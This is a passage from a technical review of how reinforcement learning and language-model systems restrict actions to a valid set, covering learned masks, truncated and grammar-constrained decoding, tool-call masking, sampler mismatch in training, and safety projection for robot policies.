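A learned mask can allow an invalid action (a false positive) or forbid a valid one (a false negative). The harm from a false positive depends partly on how likely the policy is to take the wrongly allowed action, and masked training does little to reduce that likelihood. In Craftax, the policy trained with a mask alone gave "descend" a probability of about 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid, and only the mask prevented it. If the probability is 40% and a learned mask wrongly allows the action on one step in a thousand, with independent errors, a run of 1,000 steps has a 33% chance of including at least one invalid action. An invalid action would waste a step in Craftax, but on a physical machine it could cause damage.

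A false negative never puts the policy outside the valid set, but it can be permanent, because an agent that can no longer try an action gets no evidence that the mask is wrong. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) warns that removing a valid action can irreversibly damage a policy, so it only adjusts the estimated values of forbidden actions rather than removing them. The damage is small if another action does nearly the same thing. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *No Prior Mask*, prove a limit on the loss from removing such near-duplicates.

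Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, deliberately forbid some valid actions using managers' rules of thumb, such as producing no more than twice the previous period's demand. Such masks considerably improved the scheduling of cars in a paint shop. When the task was to limit peak electricity use and the agent could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, it never learned to manage the load without a mask. But masks that were too restrictive led to worse policies, because they excluded actions that were better than those the rule of thumb suggested.

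Zahavy and colleagues designed their method to avoid removing valid commands. They tested it on Zork, a text adventure with over a thousand possible commands. If a player tries to climb a tree where there isn't one, the game replies that there is no tree, and a second network learns to predict these rejections. For each command, the program estimates a rejection score between 0 and 1, with a margin of error. It removes the command only if the lower end of that range is above a threshold, defined as the highest average score a valid command can have. They suggest setting this threshold at about 0.5, in which case a command scored 0.8 ± 0.2 is removed, but one scored 0.8 ± 0.4 stays available because its range extends down to 0.4. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the program never removes a valid command.

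The agent can still act outside the valid set under this guarantee, because invalid commands stay available until the program has enough evidence against them. Keeping the agent inside the set requires the opposite rule, which allows a command only if the upper end of its range is below the lowest average score an invalid command can have. The same margins of error would then guarantee, with the same probability, that no invalid command is allowed. But the margins are wide before the agent has any data, so this mask would forbid nearly everything at first, and the designers would have to supply some commands they know to be valid. Both guarantees also assume that the average score is a linear function of the features, which is only approximately true for features from a neural network.

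### Masks from logical rules

Sometimes the rules are given but the state has to be inferred. Sudoku forbids repeating a digit in a row or column, but a program given only a picture of the board must first read the digits. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains a network to do this without labelled digits, using only whether each move broke a rule.

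The network's output sets the probabilities in a logical circuit, which gives zero probability to impossible boards, such as one with two digits in the same cell. The program picks the most probable board, checks each move against the rules, and masks the moves that would break them. Because the rules connect different moves, one mistake can teach the agent about several others. After training on a single rule-breaking move, the method lowered the probability of four related moves, while a penalty-based method lowered only the probability of the move itself.

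Han and colleagues tested their method on 16 tasks, including Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They measured the share of training episodes with at least one violation. This share was over 98% on 14 tasks for plain PPO, and at least 99.9% on 14 tasks for PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of its penalty during training. The learned masks reduced it to between 0.1% and 6.1%. Violations were more common early in training, when the network could not yet recognise the state of the board.

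The rate is above zero because the circuit guarantees only a possible board, which may not be the correct one. If the network misclassifies a 5 as a 3, the mask will correctly apply the rules to the wrong board and may allow a second 5 in the same row. Using only the most probable board makes this worse. If the network gives a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 5, the mask treats the digit as a 3 and may allow another 5 in that row, despite the 40% chance that this would break the rules. During training, Han and colleagues already calculate the total probability that a move is valid, across all possible boards. A mask that required this probability to be above, say, 99.9% would block the risky 5. It would also block more valid moves, and its protection would still depend on how accurate the network's probabilities are.

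## Language models: restricted tokens and tool calls

A language model is a randomised policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens. Its softmax gives every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, a positive probability at every step. The vocabulary is the declared action set, and a working sampler returns only tokens from it. But the program that reads the text may accept only a correctly formed database query or a request to a tool that exists. The valid set is then much smaller than the vocabulary, and it changes with every token. Developers can shrink the model's support by removing tokens that are unlikely or would break the required format.

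### Removing unlikely tokens

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling adds tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities total at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) treats all three as truncation, since they set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the tokens they keep.

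Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.8, and rescales their probabilities to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158.

If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that make no sense, a 500-token reply sampled without truncation will contain five of them on average. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that foreign words began to appear in the English reasoning of the model MAI-Thinking-1 during training. Top-p sampling prevented this about as well as a reward for keeping to English did.

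However, truncation selects tokens by the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't exclude invalid tokens that have a high probability. If the model gives an invalid token a probability of 97%, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only that token and makes the error certain.

### Masks from a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding instead uses an outside rule, a grammar that defines all the valid outputs. For example, a grammar can define every correctly formed text in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. At each step a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and the program masks the others before the softmax. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this requires access to the probabilities of all the tokens, which OpenAI's service didn't give its users at the time. Providers have since built the method into their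 own services. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's as an example.

Most of the difficulty in building such a mask comes from what *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls token misalignment. A parser reads whole symbols of the grammar, but a model's tokens can be fragments of a symbol or span several. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small formal language with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". If a model has written "b" and then "v", the parser has not yet received a complete operator, so the program also has to track progress within the word. It can then allow a token such as "a", "l" or "o" and mask "x".

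If the mask is correct and the model may stop only where the text is complete, every finished output has the right form. But most systems also limit the number of tokens, which can cut an output off early. For example, a model can keep opening nested brackets until it reaches the limit, because each new bracket is valid as long as some longer text could close them all. Dang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, none of the widely used tools guarantee a valid output within a given number of tokens.

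Their solution is a mask that takes the remaining token budget into account. They represent the constraint as a finite automaton, a set of states with arrows that show where each token leads. Some states are marked as valid endings. The program works backwards from the token limit. At the limit, only valid endings are acceptable. One token earlier, a state is acceptable if an arrow leads from it to a valid ending, and so on back to the start. During generation, the mask allows a token only if it leads to an acceptable state. For example, if the model has opened five brackets and has five tokens left, it can only close them.

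This guarantees a complete output if one fits within the limit, but the output may not make sense. The mask may force the model to end a sentence halfway so that it can close the quotation marks in time. More generally, a grammar that allows any day from 1 to 31 accepts 31 February, and a correctly formed database query can retrieve the wrong customer's record.

### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

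A mask can also change how often the model produces each valid output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the model goes on to write a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to a valid output, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the model to write a valid ending after A, which it would otherwise do only 1% of the time.

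If the model instead wrote freely and the program kept only the valid outputs, the result would be very different. A valid output starting with A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So only 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of the valid outputs start with A. In general, the correct probability of each token is proportional to

p(token) × P(valid ending | token)

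A mask replaces the second factor with 1 if a valid ending exists and 0 if it doesn't.

Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with five-digit binary strings. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should therefore have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

This distortion never takes the output outside the valid set. Whether it does harm depends on what the mask is for. In the games of the earlier sections, the agent trained with its mask, so it could learn which valid moves led to bad outcomes later. A language model usually gets its mask after training, and the mask can then favour complete outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

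### Correcting the proportions

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) calls rejection sampling of whole outputs the most straightforward correction method. In the A/B example it takes about ten attempts on average, but a demanding format can require far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of its 500 unconstrained scripts fitted their grammar, which implies about 250 attempts per valid script.

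Park and colleagues' 2024 method, ASAp, records each invalid output it finds and subtracts that output's probability from later draws. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but that ASAp has to sample each error before it can remove it. ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. In the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those of plain masking.

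Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output and repeatedly propose a replacement, by cutting the text at a random point and writing a new masked ending. The program accepts the replacement with probability

min(1, p(new) · q(old | new) / (p(old) · q(new | old)))

where p is the model's own probability for the full text and q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. If each proposal in the A/B example is a completely new output, the program always accepts a move from A to B but accepts only one in 90 proposed moves from B to A. The share of outputs that start with A falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and 9.3% after fifty. The program can stop at any point and still have a valid output, because every proposal comes from the mask.

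Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which writes many outputs in parallel. With 1,000 copies in the A/B example, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. The program weights each copy by the probability of a valid ending, which gives the A copies a total weight of 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the B copies 100 × 0.9 = 90. When the program redraws the copies in proportion to these weights, about 9% start with A, which is the correct share. With only five copies, there is a 59% chance that all start with A, and reweighting can't then produce one that starts with B. Dang and colleagues train a simpler model to estimate which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending, which reduces the number of copies needed.

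Özgü and colleagues estimate the missing factor directly. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and record whether each is valid. They then train a small classifier to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser's state, and multiply each allowed token's probability by the prediction. In tests on 14 grammars, the simpler of their two main versions was closer to the correct distribution than masking was on 12. Its average KL divergence from that distribution was about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking and 0.35 for ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar because of the computation it requires. The simpler version took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. They suggest that it was faster than masking because it avoided choices that forced long endings. It did worse than masking on one of the four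 database queries they also tested.

Errors in this classifier are much less serious than errors in the predicted masks for Craftax, because the classifier only reweights tokens that the exact mask already allows. A bad prediction can distort the proportions but can't produce an invalid output.

### Tool calls

Many language models can also act through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, usually in JSON, and other software reads this text and runs the tool. The tools and the arguments they accept therefore form a second action set, in addition to the vocabulary. If the only tools are "get_weather" and "get_time", a call to "get_forecast" uses only tokens from the vocabulary but is outside the tool action set.

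A grammar can include the list of tools and the type of each argument. With a correct mask and enough tokens, the model then can't write malformed JSON, name a tool that doesn't exist or put a word where a tool expects a number. A typical grammar still allows an order number that isn't in the database, because the designers would have to list every existing order to exclude it. It also allows a correctly formed call that does harm.

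Masking can also hide a mistake. Suppose the model has written "get_" and gives "forecast" a probability of 90%, "weather" 6% and "time" 4%, but no "get_forecast" tool exists. Without a mask, the model will probably call the nonexistent tool, receive an error message and be able to try again. With a mask, it has a 40% chance of calling "get_time", and the software runs that call like any other. A program could record how much probability the mask removes, here 90%, and stop or ask the model again when the figure is high. It also helps if the grammar includes an option to call no tool.

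Training can reduce invalid calls without a mask. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 in simulated workplaces and online services, some with more than 50 tools, and rewarded calls with valid argument types and values. Some tasks described tools the model didn't need, to discourage unnecessary calls. Like the penalties in μRTS, such rewards can make invalid calls rare but not impossible.

### Training on truncated samples

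Truncation causes a further problem when a model learns from its own text. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model typically writes a group of answers to each question, and the update makes the better answers more likely. If the sampler uses top-k or top-p but the update uses the full softmax, the two distributions have different supports, which is the same problem as naive masking, with the truncated set as the mask.

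Many training programs correct for differences between the sampler and the policy by multiplying each sample's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the policy's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. This requires the sampler to be able to produce every token that the policy can. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable* that sampling from the full softmax meets this condition but top-k or top-p can break it, so they turned top-p off in their experiments.

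The five-token example shows why the ratio can't correct for the tokens that top-p removes. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 95% of the probability, so every kept token has the same ratio, 0.95. The correction therefore shrinks the whole update by 5% without changing its direction. The removed tokens never appear in the samples, so the correction can't reweight them.

In naive masking, the error for each action was the average reward times the difference between its masked and unmasked probabilities, so subtracting the average reward removed it. Language-model training usually subtracts the average reward of each group of answers. But Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that this isn't enough when answers differ in length. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and a reward of 0. After subtracting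 the average of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero. But if each token counts equally in the update, the average per token is (100 × 0.5 − 300 × 0.5)/400 = −0.25.

In the five-token example, before multiplying by the learning rate, this average changes the most likely token's score by −0.25 × (0.526 − 0.50), or about −0.007. It changes the score of the fourth token, which top-p removed, by −0.25 × (0 − 0.04), or +0.01. Training therefore raises the probability of a token that the model never sampled and that no reward supports. The sampler then discards more probability at the next step, which makes the error larger. Top-p limits this growth because it never discards more than 1 − p, but top-k has no such limit. As with the clipped Gaussian whose mean drifts past the bound, every executed action stays inside the set while the policy moves outside it.

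Wang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a negative average raises entropy and a positive one lowers it. Their result covers top-k, top-p and any other sampler that favours the policy's more likely tokens. The sign can depend on details such as how answers that hit the length limit are treated. In their experiments, counting these answers as failures raised entropy, while leaving them out of the update but still counting them as zeros in the group average lowered it.

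They trained a two-billion-parameter model on maths problems, sampling with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95 and counting over-long answers as failures. With no correction, its accuracy on new problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. In shorter runs, exact importance ratios removed only 2% of the effect on entropy. Adjusting the rewards so that the average per token was zero only delayed the collapse. Wrong answers tend to pass through states where the model is less confident, and truncation discards more probability there, so part of the error remains even when the average is zero.

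### Replaying the mask

The solution is to give the learner the same support as the sampler. While generating the text, the program records which tokens it kept at each position. During the update, it sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the learner's softmax covers only the kept tokens. DeepSeek (2025) used this method, which it calls "Keep Sampling Mask", to train its V3.2 model, and found that combining it with top-p kept the model's language consistent. Microsoft AI adopted the method from DeepSeek and writes that training could diverge within a few steps without it.

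Wang and colleagues tested the principle in controlled runs. The two-billion-parameter model that collapsed without a correction reached 69.2% accuracy after 100 steps when the learner renormalised over the kept tokens. A nine-billion-parameter model scored 84.2% after ten steps with renormalisation and 75.3% without it. Sampling without truncation gave 84.0%, which suggests that the mismatch, rather than truncation itself, lowered accuracy. The larger model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

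Replay takes extra storage and computation. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens and one bit per token, a mask takes up about 19 kilobytes per position, or 2.4 gigabytes for an answer of 128,000 tokens. If top-k keeps only 20 tokens, a list of their token IDs takes up about 10 megabytes for the same answer. A program can avoid this storage by recomputing the kept set from the learner's own scores, as Wang and colleagues did. But small numerical differences between the generating and the learning software put about 0.06% of the sampled tokens outside the recomputed set. Giving these tokens a probability of zero would require the learner to take the logarithm of zero, so Wang and colleagues added each sampled token back to its set.

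Replay holds the kept set fixed during each update, although the set depends on the model's parameters and can change afterwards. The removed tokens also get no direct update at that position, so their scores may be unreliable. A model trained this way may produce more stray tokens if someone later runs it without truncation, much as the μRTS agents chose invalid units once their mask was removed.

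The same approach works with other masks. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the grammar-masked sampler itself as the policy and rewards each complete output. In the A/B example, a model trained this way could learn to avoid A if the forced endings scored badly. Training with a truncated support is older than these systems. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) took its top-p mask from a copy of the policy that was updated only periodically.

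Matching the supports doesn't remove the small numerical differences between sampler and learner. Yang and colleagues note that the sampler also often runs an older version of the model. In one of their runs, where the sampler could lag by up to eight updates, the score on a maths benchmark peaked at about 0.34 and later fell to 0.14, even though top-p was off.

### How common the mismatch is

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a survey of 19 training programs and 123 reports and public recipes. They counted 55 reports and recipes that disclosed how they sampled during training, and seven of these (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch. Five used truncation, and two sampled at a temperature that the learner didn't apply. Another 50 did not disclose their sampler, including most reports on large models, so the 13% describes public recipes rather than the industry as a whole.

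Of the 19 training programs, four corrected for truncation automatically, three offered a correction as an option, and one did not allow training with truncation. The other eleven had no correction, though about half of them left truncation off by default. ROLL, one of the eleven, truncated by default, sampling at a temperature of 0.95 with top-p at 0.7 and top-k at 50, and corrected for none of these settings.

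The survey also cites three test runs by developers of TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face. In each run, the developers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps and measured the entropy of its token choices over the last 20 steps.

| Sampling and update | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 512, full softmax in the update | 3.63 |
| Top-p at 1.0 | 0.69 |
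| Truncated sampling, renormalised update | 0.54 |

An entropy of 3.63 is the same as choosing among about 38 equally likely tokens at every step, and an entropy of 0.69 is the same as choosing between two. The first run already used importance ratios against the truncated distribution. With only one run per setting, the small gap between 0.69 and 0.54 could be due to chance. But the much higher entropy of the first run is consistent with Wang and colleagues' own repeated experiments.

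## Replacing or projecting actions after they are sampled

Masks and truncated distributions require the set of valid actions before the policy samples. Checking one action is often easier than working out the whole set. For example, a drone's computer may have time to test a single proposed command but not to find every safe one. In that case, designers can let the policy sample any action and correct invalid ones before they reach the motors. Replacement swaps an invalid action for some valid one, while projection moves it to the nearest valid one.

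### The two formulas

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define both corrections with a safety function φ(s, a). It equals 1 if the program can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Replacement executes

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement ψ(s) depends on the state but not on the rejected action. It can be drawn uniformly at random from the safe actions or supplied by a failsafe controller, such as a program that brakes. The controller needs to supply only one safe action per state, so it also works where computing the full safe set would take too long.

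Projection instead solves an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1

Projection is the same as clipping if the safe set is a box and distance is measured in a straight line. The two differ when the motors' limits are coupled, as with the two motors that share a power supply and must keep |a₁| + |a₂| at most 1. A sample of (1, 0.4) is within each motor's own limit, so clipping doesn't change it, but it needs 1.4 times the available power. Projection subtracts 0.2 from each value, so the motors execute (0.8, 0.2). Projection also requires a meaningful distance between actions. The can robot's actions have none, because neither "search" nor "wait" is closer to "recharge", so its designers would have to use replacement.

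### A safe action in every state

Neither formula works in a state that has no safe action. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it will not have hit anything, but it will be 15 metres from the wall and no correction can prevent a crash. The safety function must therefore reject "keep speed" when the car is still 30 metres away.

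Krasowski and colleagues define the function so that it approves an action only if every state that could follow is safe and itself has an approved action. By induction, a system that starts in a state with an approved action will always have one. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

This proof needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, limits on outside disturbances, and measurements of the state with a known maximum error. If a gust of wind exceeds the assumed maximum, a drone can end up in a state with no approved action. Without a firm limit on disturbances, designers can only limit the probability of harm, as some of the shields in the next section do.

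A learned safety function is even weaker. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested five methods on two tasks in which a simulated spaceship must avoid walls. The methods estimated the set of safe actions from earlier random flights and projected any action outside that set onto it. Depending on the method and task, between 11% and 92% of training episodes ended in a violation.

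Even when the safety function is right, projection puts actions exactly on the edge of the safe set, where a small rounding error can make them unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues also found that an action at the edge often leaves a smaller safe set at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave little of it. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set.

### What the environment receives

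The corrections produce very different behaviour from the same policy. Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the safe range in the current state is −1 to 0.5. About 37% of samples are above 0.5, and almost none are below −1.

| Correction | Average executed action | Share at exactly 0.5 | Share below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0% | 9% |
| Projection | 0.32 | 37% | 9% |
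| Uniform replacement | 0.05 | 0% | 34% |
| Failsafe action of 0 | 0.14 | 0% | 9% |
| Truncation | 0.22 | 0% | 14% |

Projection moves the 37% to the limit. Uniform replacement spreads it evenly from −1 to 0.5, so two thirds of the replacements are negative, even though the policy rarely samples a negative action. Truncation multiplies the density inside the range by 1.59 without changing its shape.

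All four corrections keep the executed action in the safe range, so the main difference between them is performance. If the best action is at the limit, projection often executes it. If the limit is the edge of a cliff, a designer may prefer a correction that moves the action well away from it.

### When projection leaves no gradient

Algorithms that differentiate the critic's prediction get no gradient through clipping when an action is out of range. The same happens with projection if it is the policy's last layer. Suppose the best action is 0.2, but a deterministic policy outputs 0.6, which is clipped to 0.5. Lowering the output to 0.59 would still result in 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the policy gets no signal to move towards 0.2.

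Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, identified this problem in reinforcement learning with constrained actions. They expect it to be worst early in training, when the network's outputs are likely to be far from the valid set. The zero gradient is correct, because a small change to the policy would make no difference, whereas the bias from using clipped samples is an estimation error.

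Randomness helps the policy get a gradient only when its mean is near the safe range. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 63% of samples fall in that range and provide a gradient. With a mean of 1.4 and the same standard deviation, only about one in 740 does.

With several motors, projection onto an edge removes only part of the gradient. In the shared-power example, (1, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6) both project to (0.8, 0.2), so moving a sample straight outwards from the edge doesn't change the projected action, but moving it parallel to the edge does. Projection onto a corner removes the whole gradient, because every sample in a region around (1.5, 0.3) and (1.6, −0.2) projects to the same point, (1, 0).

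*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this many-to-one mapping action aliasing, and compares two ways of building the projection into a learning program. If the projection is part of the policy, the gradient passes through it and loses its outward component entirely. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed action and has to learn from data that 0.6 and 0.9 have the same value. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable results are the same, so the choice only affects how well the agent learns. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that version matched or beat the other in a range of environments.

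The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the penalty is squared, an output of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.01 with a slope of 0.2, which pushes the output back towards 0.5. Once the output is inside the range, the penalty is zero and the critic's gradient can move the output to 0.2.

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection. Their method finds the valid action that lies furthest in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate, moves part of the way there from the current valid action, and trains the network to output the result. In the example, the critic's estimate is higher for lower actions, so the furthest valid action is −1. Moving 10% of the way there from 0.5 gives 0.35, which the network learns to output instead of 0.6. If the valid set is convex, every such step stays inside it. The network only approximates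 these results, though, so the program still has to correct its output.

### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options for what the program can learn from after a correction: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for needing correction, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

As with clipping, a policy gradient method should use the proposed action. How large an error the executed action causes depends on the correction. In the example with a mean of 0.4, suppose the reward equals the executed action. The gradient for the mean is then:

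| Correction | True gradient | Estimate from proposed actions | Estimate from executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Uniform replacement | −0.31 | −0.31 | 1.44 |

With projection, using the executed action gives an estimate that has the right sign but is too small. With uniform replacement, the estimate has the wrong sign and would raise the mean. The mean should fall, because raising it makes more samples unsafe and their replacements average −0.25. Subtracting the average reward first improves the projection estimate to 0.48 but makes the replacement estimate slightly worse, at 1.62.

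This fits what Krasowski and colleagues found. Averaged over five learning algorithms, training on the executed actions helped with projection and hurt with replacement. They suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, which makes the executed action less likely under the policy.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so training them on executed actions does less harm. On the simpler of the two test tasks, balancing a pendulum, a perfect score is 0. The off-policy algorithm TD3 scored −0.07 with projection and executed actions, while the discrete version of PPO scored −0.52 with executed actions and −0.15 with proposed ones. But as with clipping, a critic trained only on executed actions can give the policy inaccurate value estimates for proposed actions outside the set.

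The penalised proposal worked best overall, with the highest rewards and the fewest interventions under both corrections, even though the penalty was just a constant. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a more carefully tuned penalty, since an agent can learn to avoid it without doing the task.

### Replacement against masking

The 2022 benchmark was the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same control tasks. Its main task was to steady a simulated two-dimensional drone under random disturbances of limited size. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO, using ten random seeds for each setting. Agents with replacement, projection or masking never violated the safety limits, while unprotected agents did so throughout training, even after their performance had levelled off.

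Uniform replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. The gradients in the table above suggest why it intervened less than projection. Replacing an unsafe action with a random one usually loses the agent reward, so the agent learns to stay away from the limit. Projection executes an action close to the one the policy proposed, so the agent has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

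In the later experiments by Stolz and colleagues, by contrast, masks beat uniform replacement on Seeker and the walking robot and roughly matched it on the two drone tasks. At least three things had changed:

- The 2022 ranking averages over five algorithms, while the 2024 experiments used only PPO, with settings tuned separately for each method.
- The 2022 mask could represent only a box with the same centre as the full action range. The 2024 masks handled other convex shapes. When Stolz and colleagues tried to restrict the safe set to a box in their own two-dimensional drone task, they often found no solution.
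- The safe sets took up different shares of the action range. From the Seeker and drone results, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the safe set is not too small.

The walking robot does not fit this last suggestion. Its valid set was the smallest, at about 8% of the range, yet masking had its largest lead there. This is probably because replacement overrides most of an untrained policy's proposals, and a random command to six motors gives the agent almost no information about the action it proposed. The ray mask, however, keeps the direction of the proposal relative to the centre of the set.

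The benchmark's conclusion that replacement works best therefore applies to its two tasks and its simple mask. Neither study tested the truncated policies with accurate probabilities that Stolz and colleagues later developed, and the 2024 study did not include projection.

### Policies that build an action step by step

Many newer robot policies generate actions from random noise instead of outputting the parameters of a Gaussian. A flow policy moves the noise in small steps, in directions that a network predicts, until it becomes an action. A diffusion policy removes the noise in stages. Developers usually train both kinds to imitate demonstrations, so one might expect a policy to respect the robot's limits if every demonstration does.

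*Streaming Flow Policy* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument of this kind. Its training method surrounds each demonstrated movement with a narrow Gaussian tube, and the ideal policy's density is a weighted average of these tubes. If every tube has a density below some small ε outside the joint limits, so does the average. The paper concludes that the chance of violating the limits is "extremely low".

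A Gaussian tube has tails, so some of its probability lies outside the limits. That share may not be low if a demonstration comes close to a limit. A tube with a standard deviation of 0.01 whose centre is 0.02 inside the limit has 2.3% of its probability outside. Jiang and colleagues remove this source of violations by switching off the initial noise when the robot runs, but the trained network can still differ from the ideal one.

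In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often such policies break their limits. They trained two large robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, to control a simulated two-armed robot with 12 arm joints. For each task, they set the joint limits to the lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so the training data never broke them. π0.5 kept all its joints within the limits on only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM on 23%. With added limits on how far a joint could move per step, the figures fell to 48% and 20%.

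Individual joints did better than these totals suggest. If the joints were independent and equally reliable, 51% would mean that each stayed within its limits on about 95% of steps. Many of the violations may also have been tiny, because several limits were exactly 0, apparently a joint's resting position, and any overshoot counted as a violation. Still, the result shows that training on demonstrations that stay within the limits does not guarantee that the policy will.

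Brahmanage and colleagues train a flow, an invertible network, to map Gaussian noise to the set of valid actions. A reinforcement learning policy then chooses the noise. This avoids the zero gradient because different noise leads to different actions. On eight simulated robot tasks, the flow produced invalid actions on 0.01% to 5% of training steps, compared with 3% to 97% for SAC with projection, and the rewards were similar.

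Part of the remaining error comes from the training target, whose density falls as e^(−1000v), where v is the size of the violation. A violation of 0.01 makes an action about 22,000 times less likely than a valid one, but a violation of 0.001 makes it only 2.7 times less likely. The program therefore guarantees valid actions by projecting any invalid action that the flow produces, though the flow makes these corrections rarer.

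### ActSafeGuard

Ma and colleagues' own method, ActSafeGuard, enforces the limits at every step of the flow. It starts with noise that already lies in the valid set. At each step, the network proposes a move d from the current point x, and the program calculates the fraction α of that move at which it would hit the nearest limit. For limits of the form gᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ, this is

α = the smallest value of (bᵢ − gᵢ · x) / (gᵢ · d), over all limits i that the move approaches

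The program then moves the point by d if α is at least 1, and by αd otherwise. For example, if the limit is 0.5, the point starts at 0.3 and the proposed move is 0.4, then α is one half and the point stops at the limit. Every point along the way is valid, so the final action is too. The proof requires a valid starting point and correct, explicitly stated limits. It applies to the commanded positions, which the physical arm may not follow exactly.

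With several joints, ActSafeGuard shortens the whole move and keeps its direction, whereas projection can change it. ActSafeGuard applies the same rule during training, so the network learns with the correction in place.

The table shows the average success rate over four tasks, such as lifting a pot and hanging up a mug, with 100 attempts per task. The projection method corrected each flow step, but only after training, while clipping corrected only the finished action. All three methods kept every executed step within the limits.

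| Method | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed limits | Fast-WAM, range over both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.25% | 75.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection | 74.75% | 76.25% | 75.5–76.25% |
| Clipping | 77.25% | 76.75% | 79.5–81.75% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 81.5% | 82–83% |

The Fast-WAM column gives ranges because the paper's main text and appendix assign the results to opposite settings. ActSafeGuard beat projection by 5 to 8 percentage points in every comparison. It beat clipping by 1 to 5 points, but part of that lead could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

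The comparison also changes two things at once, because ActSafeGuard corrects actions differently from projection and does so during training. Training with the limits is probably not enough by itself, since GaugeFlow, which also trains with them, reached 75% with π0.5 under position limits, no better than the uncorrected model.

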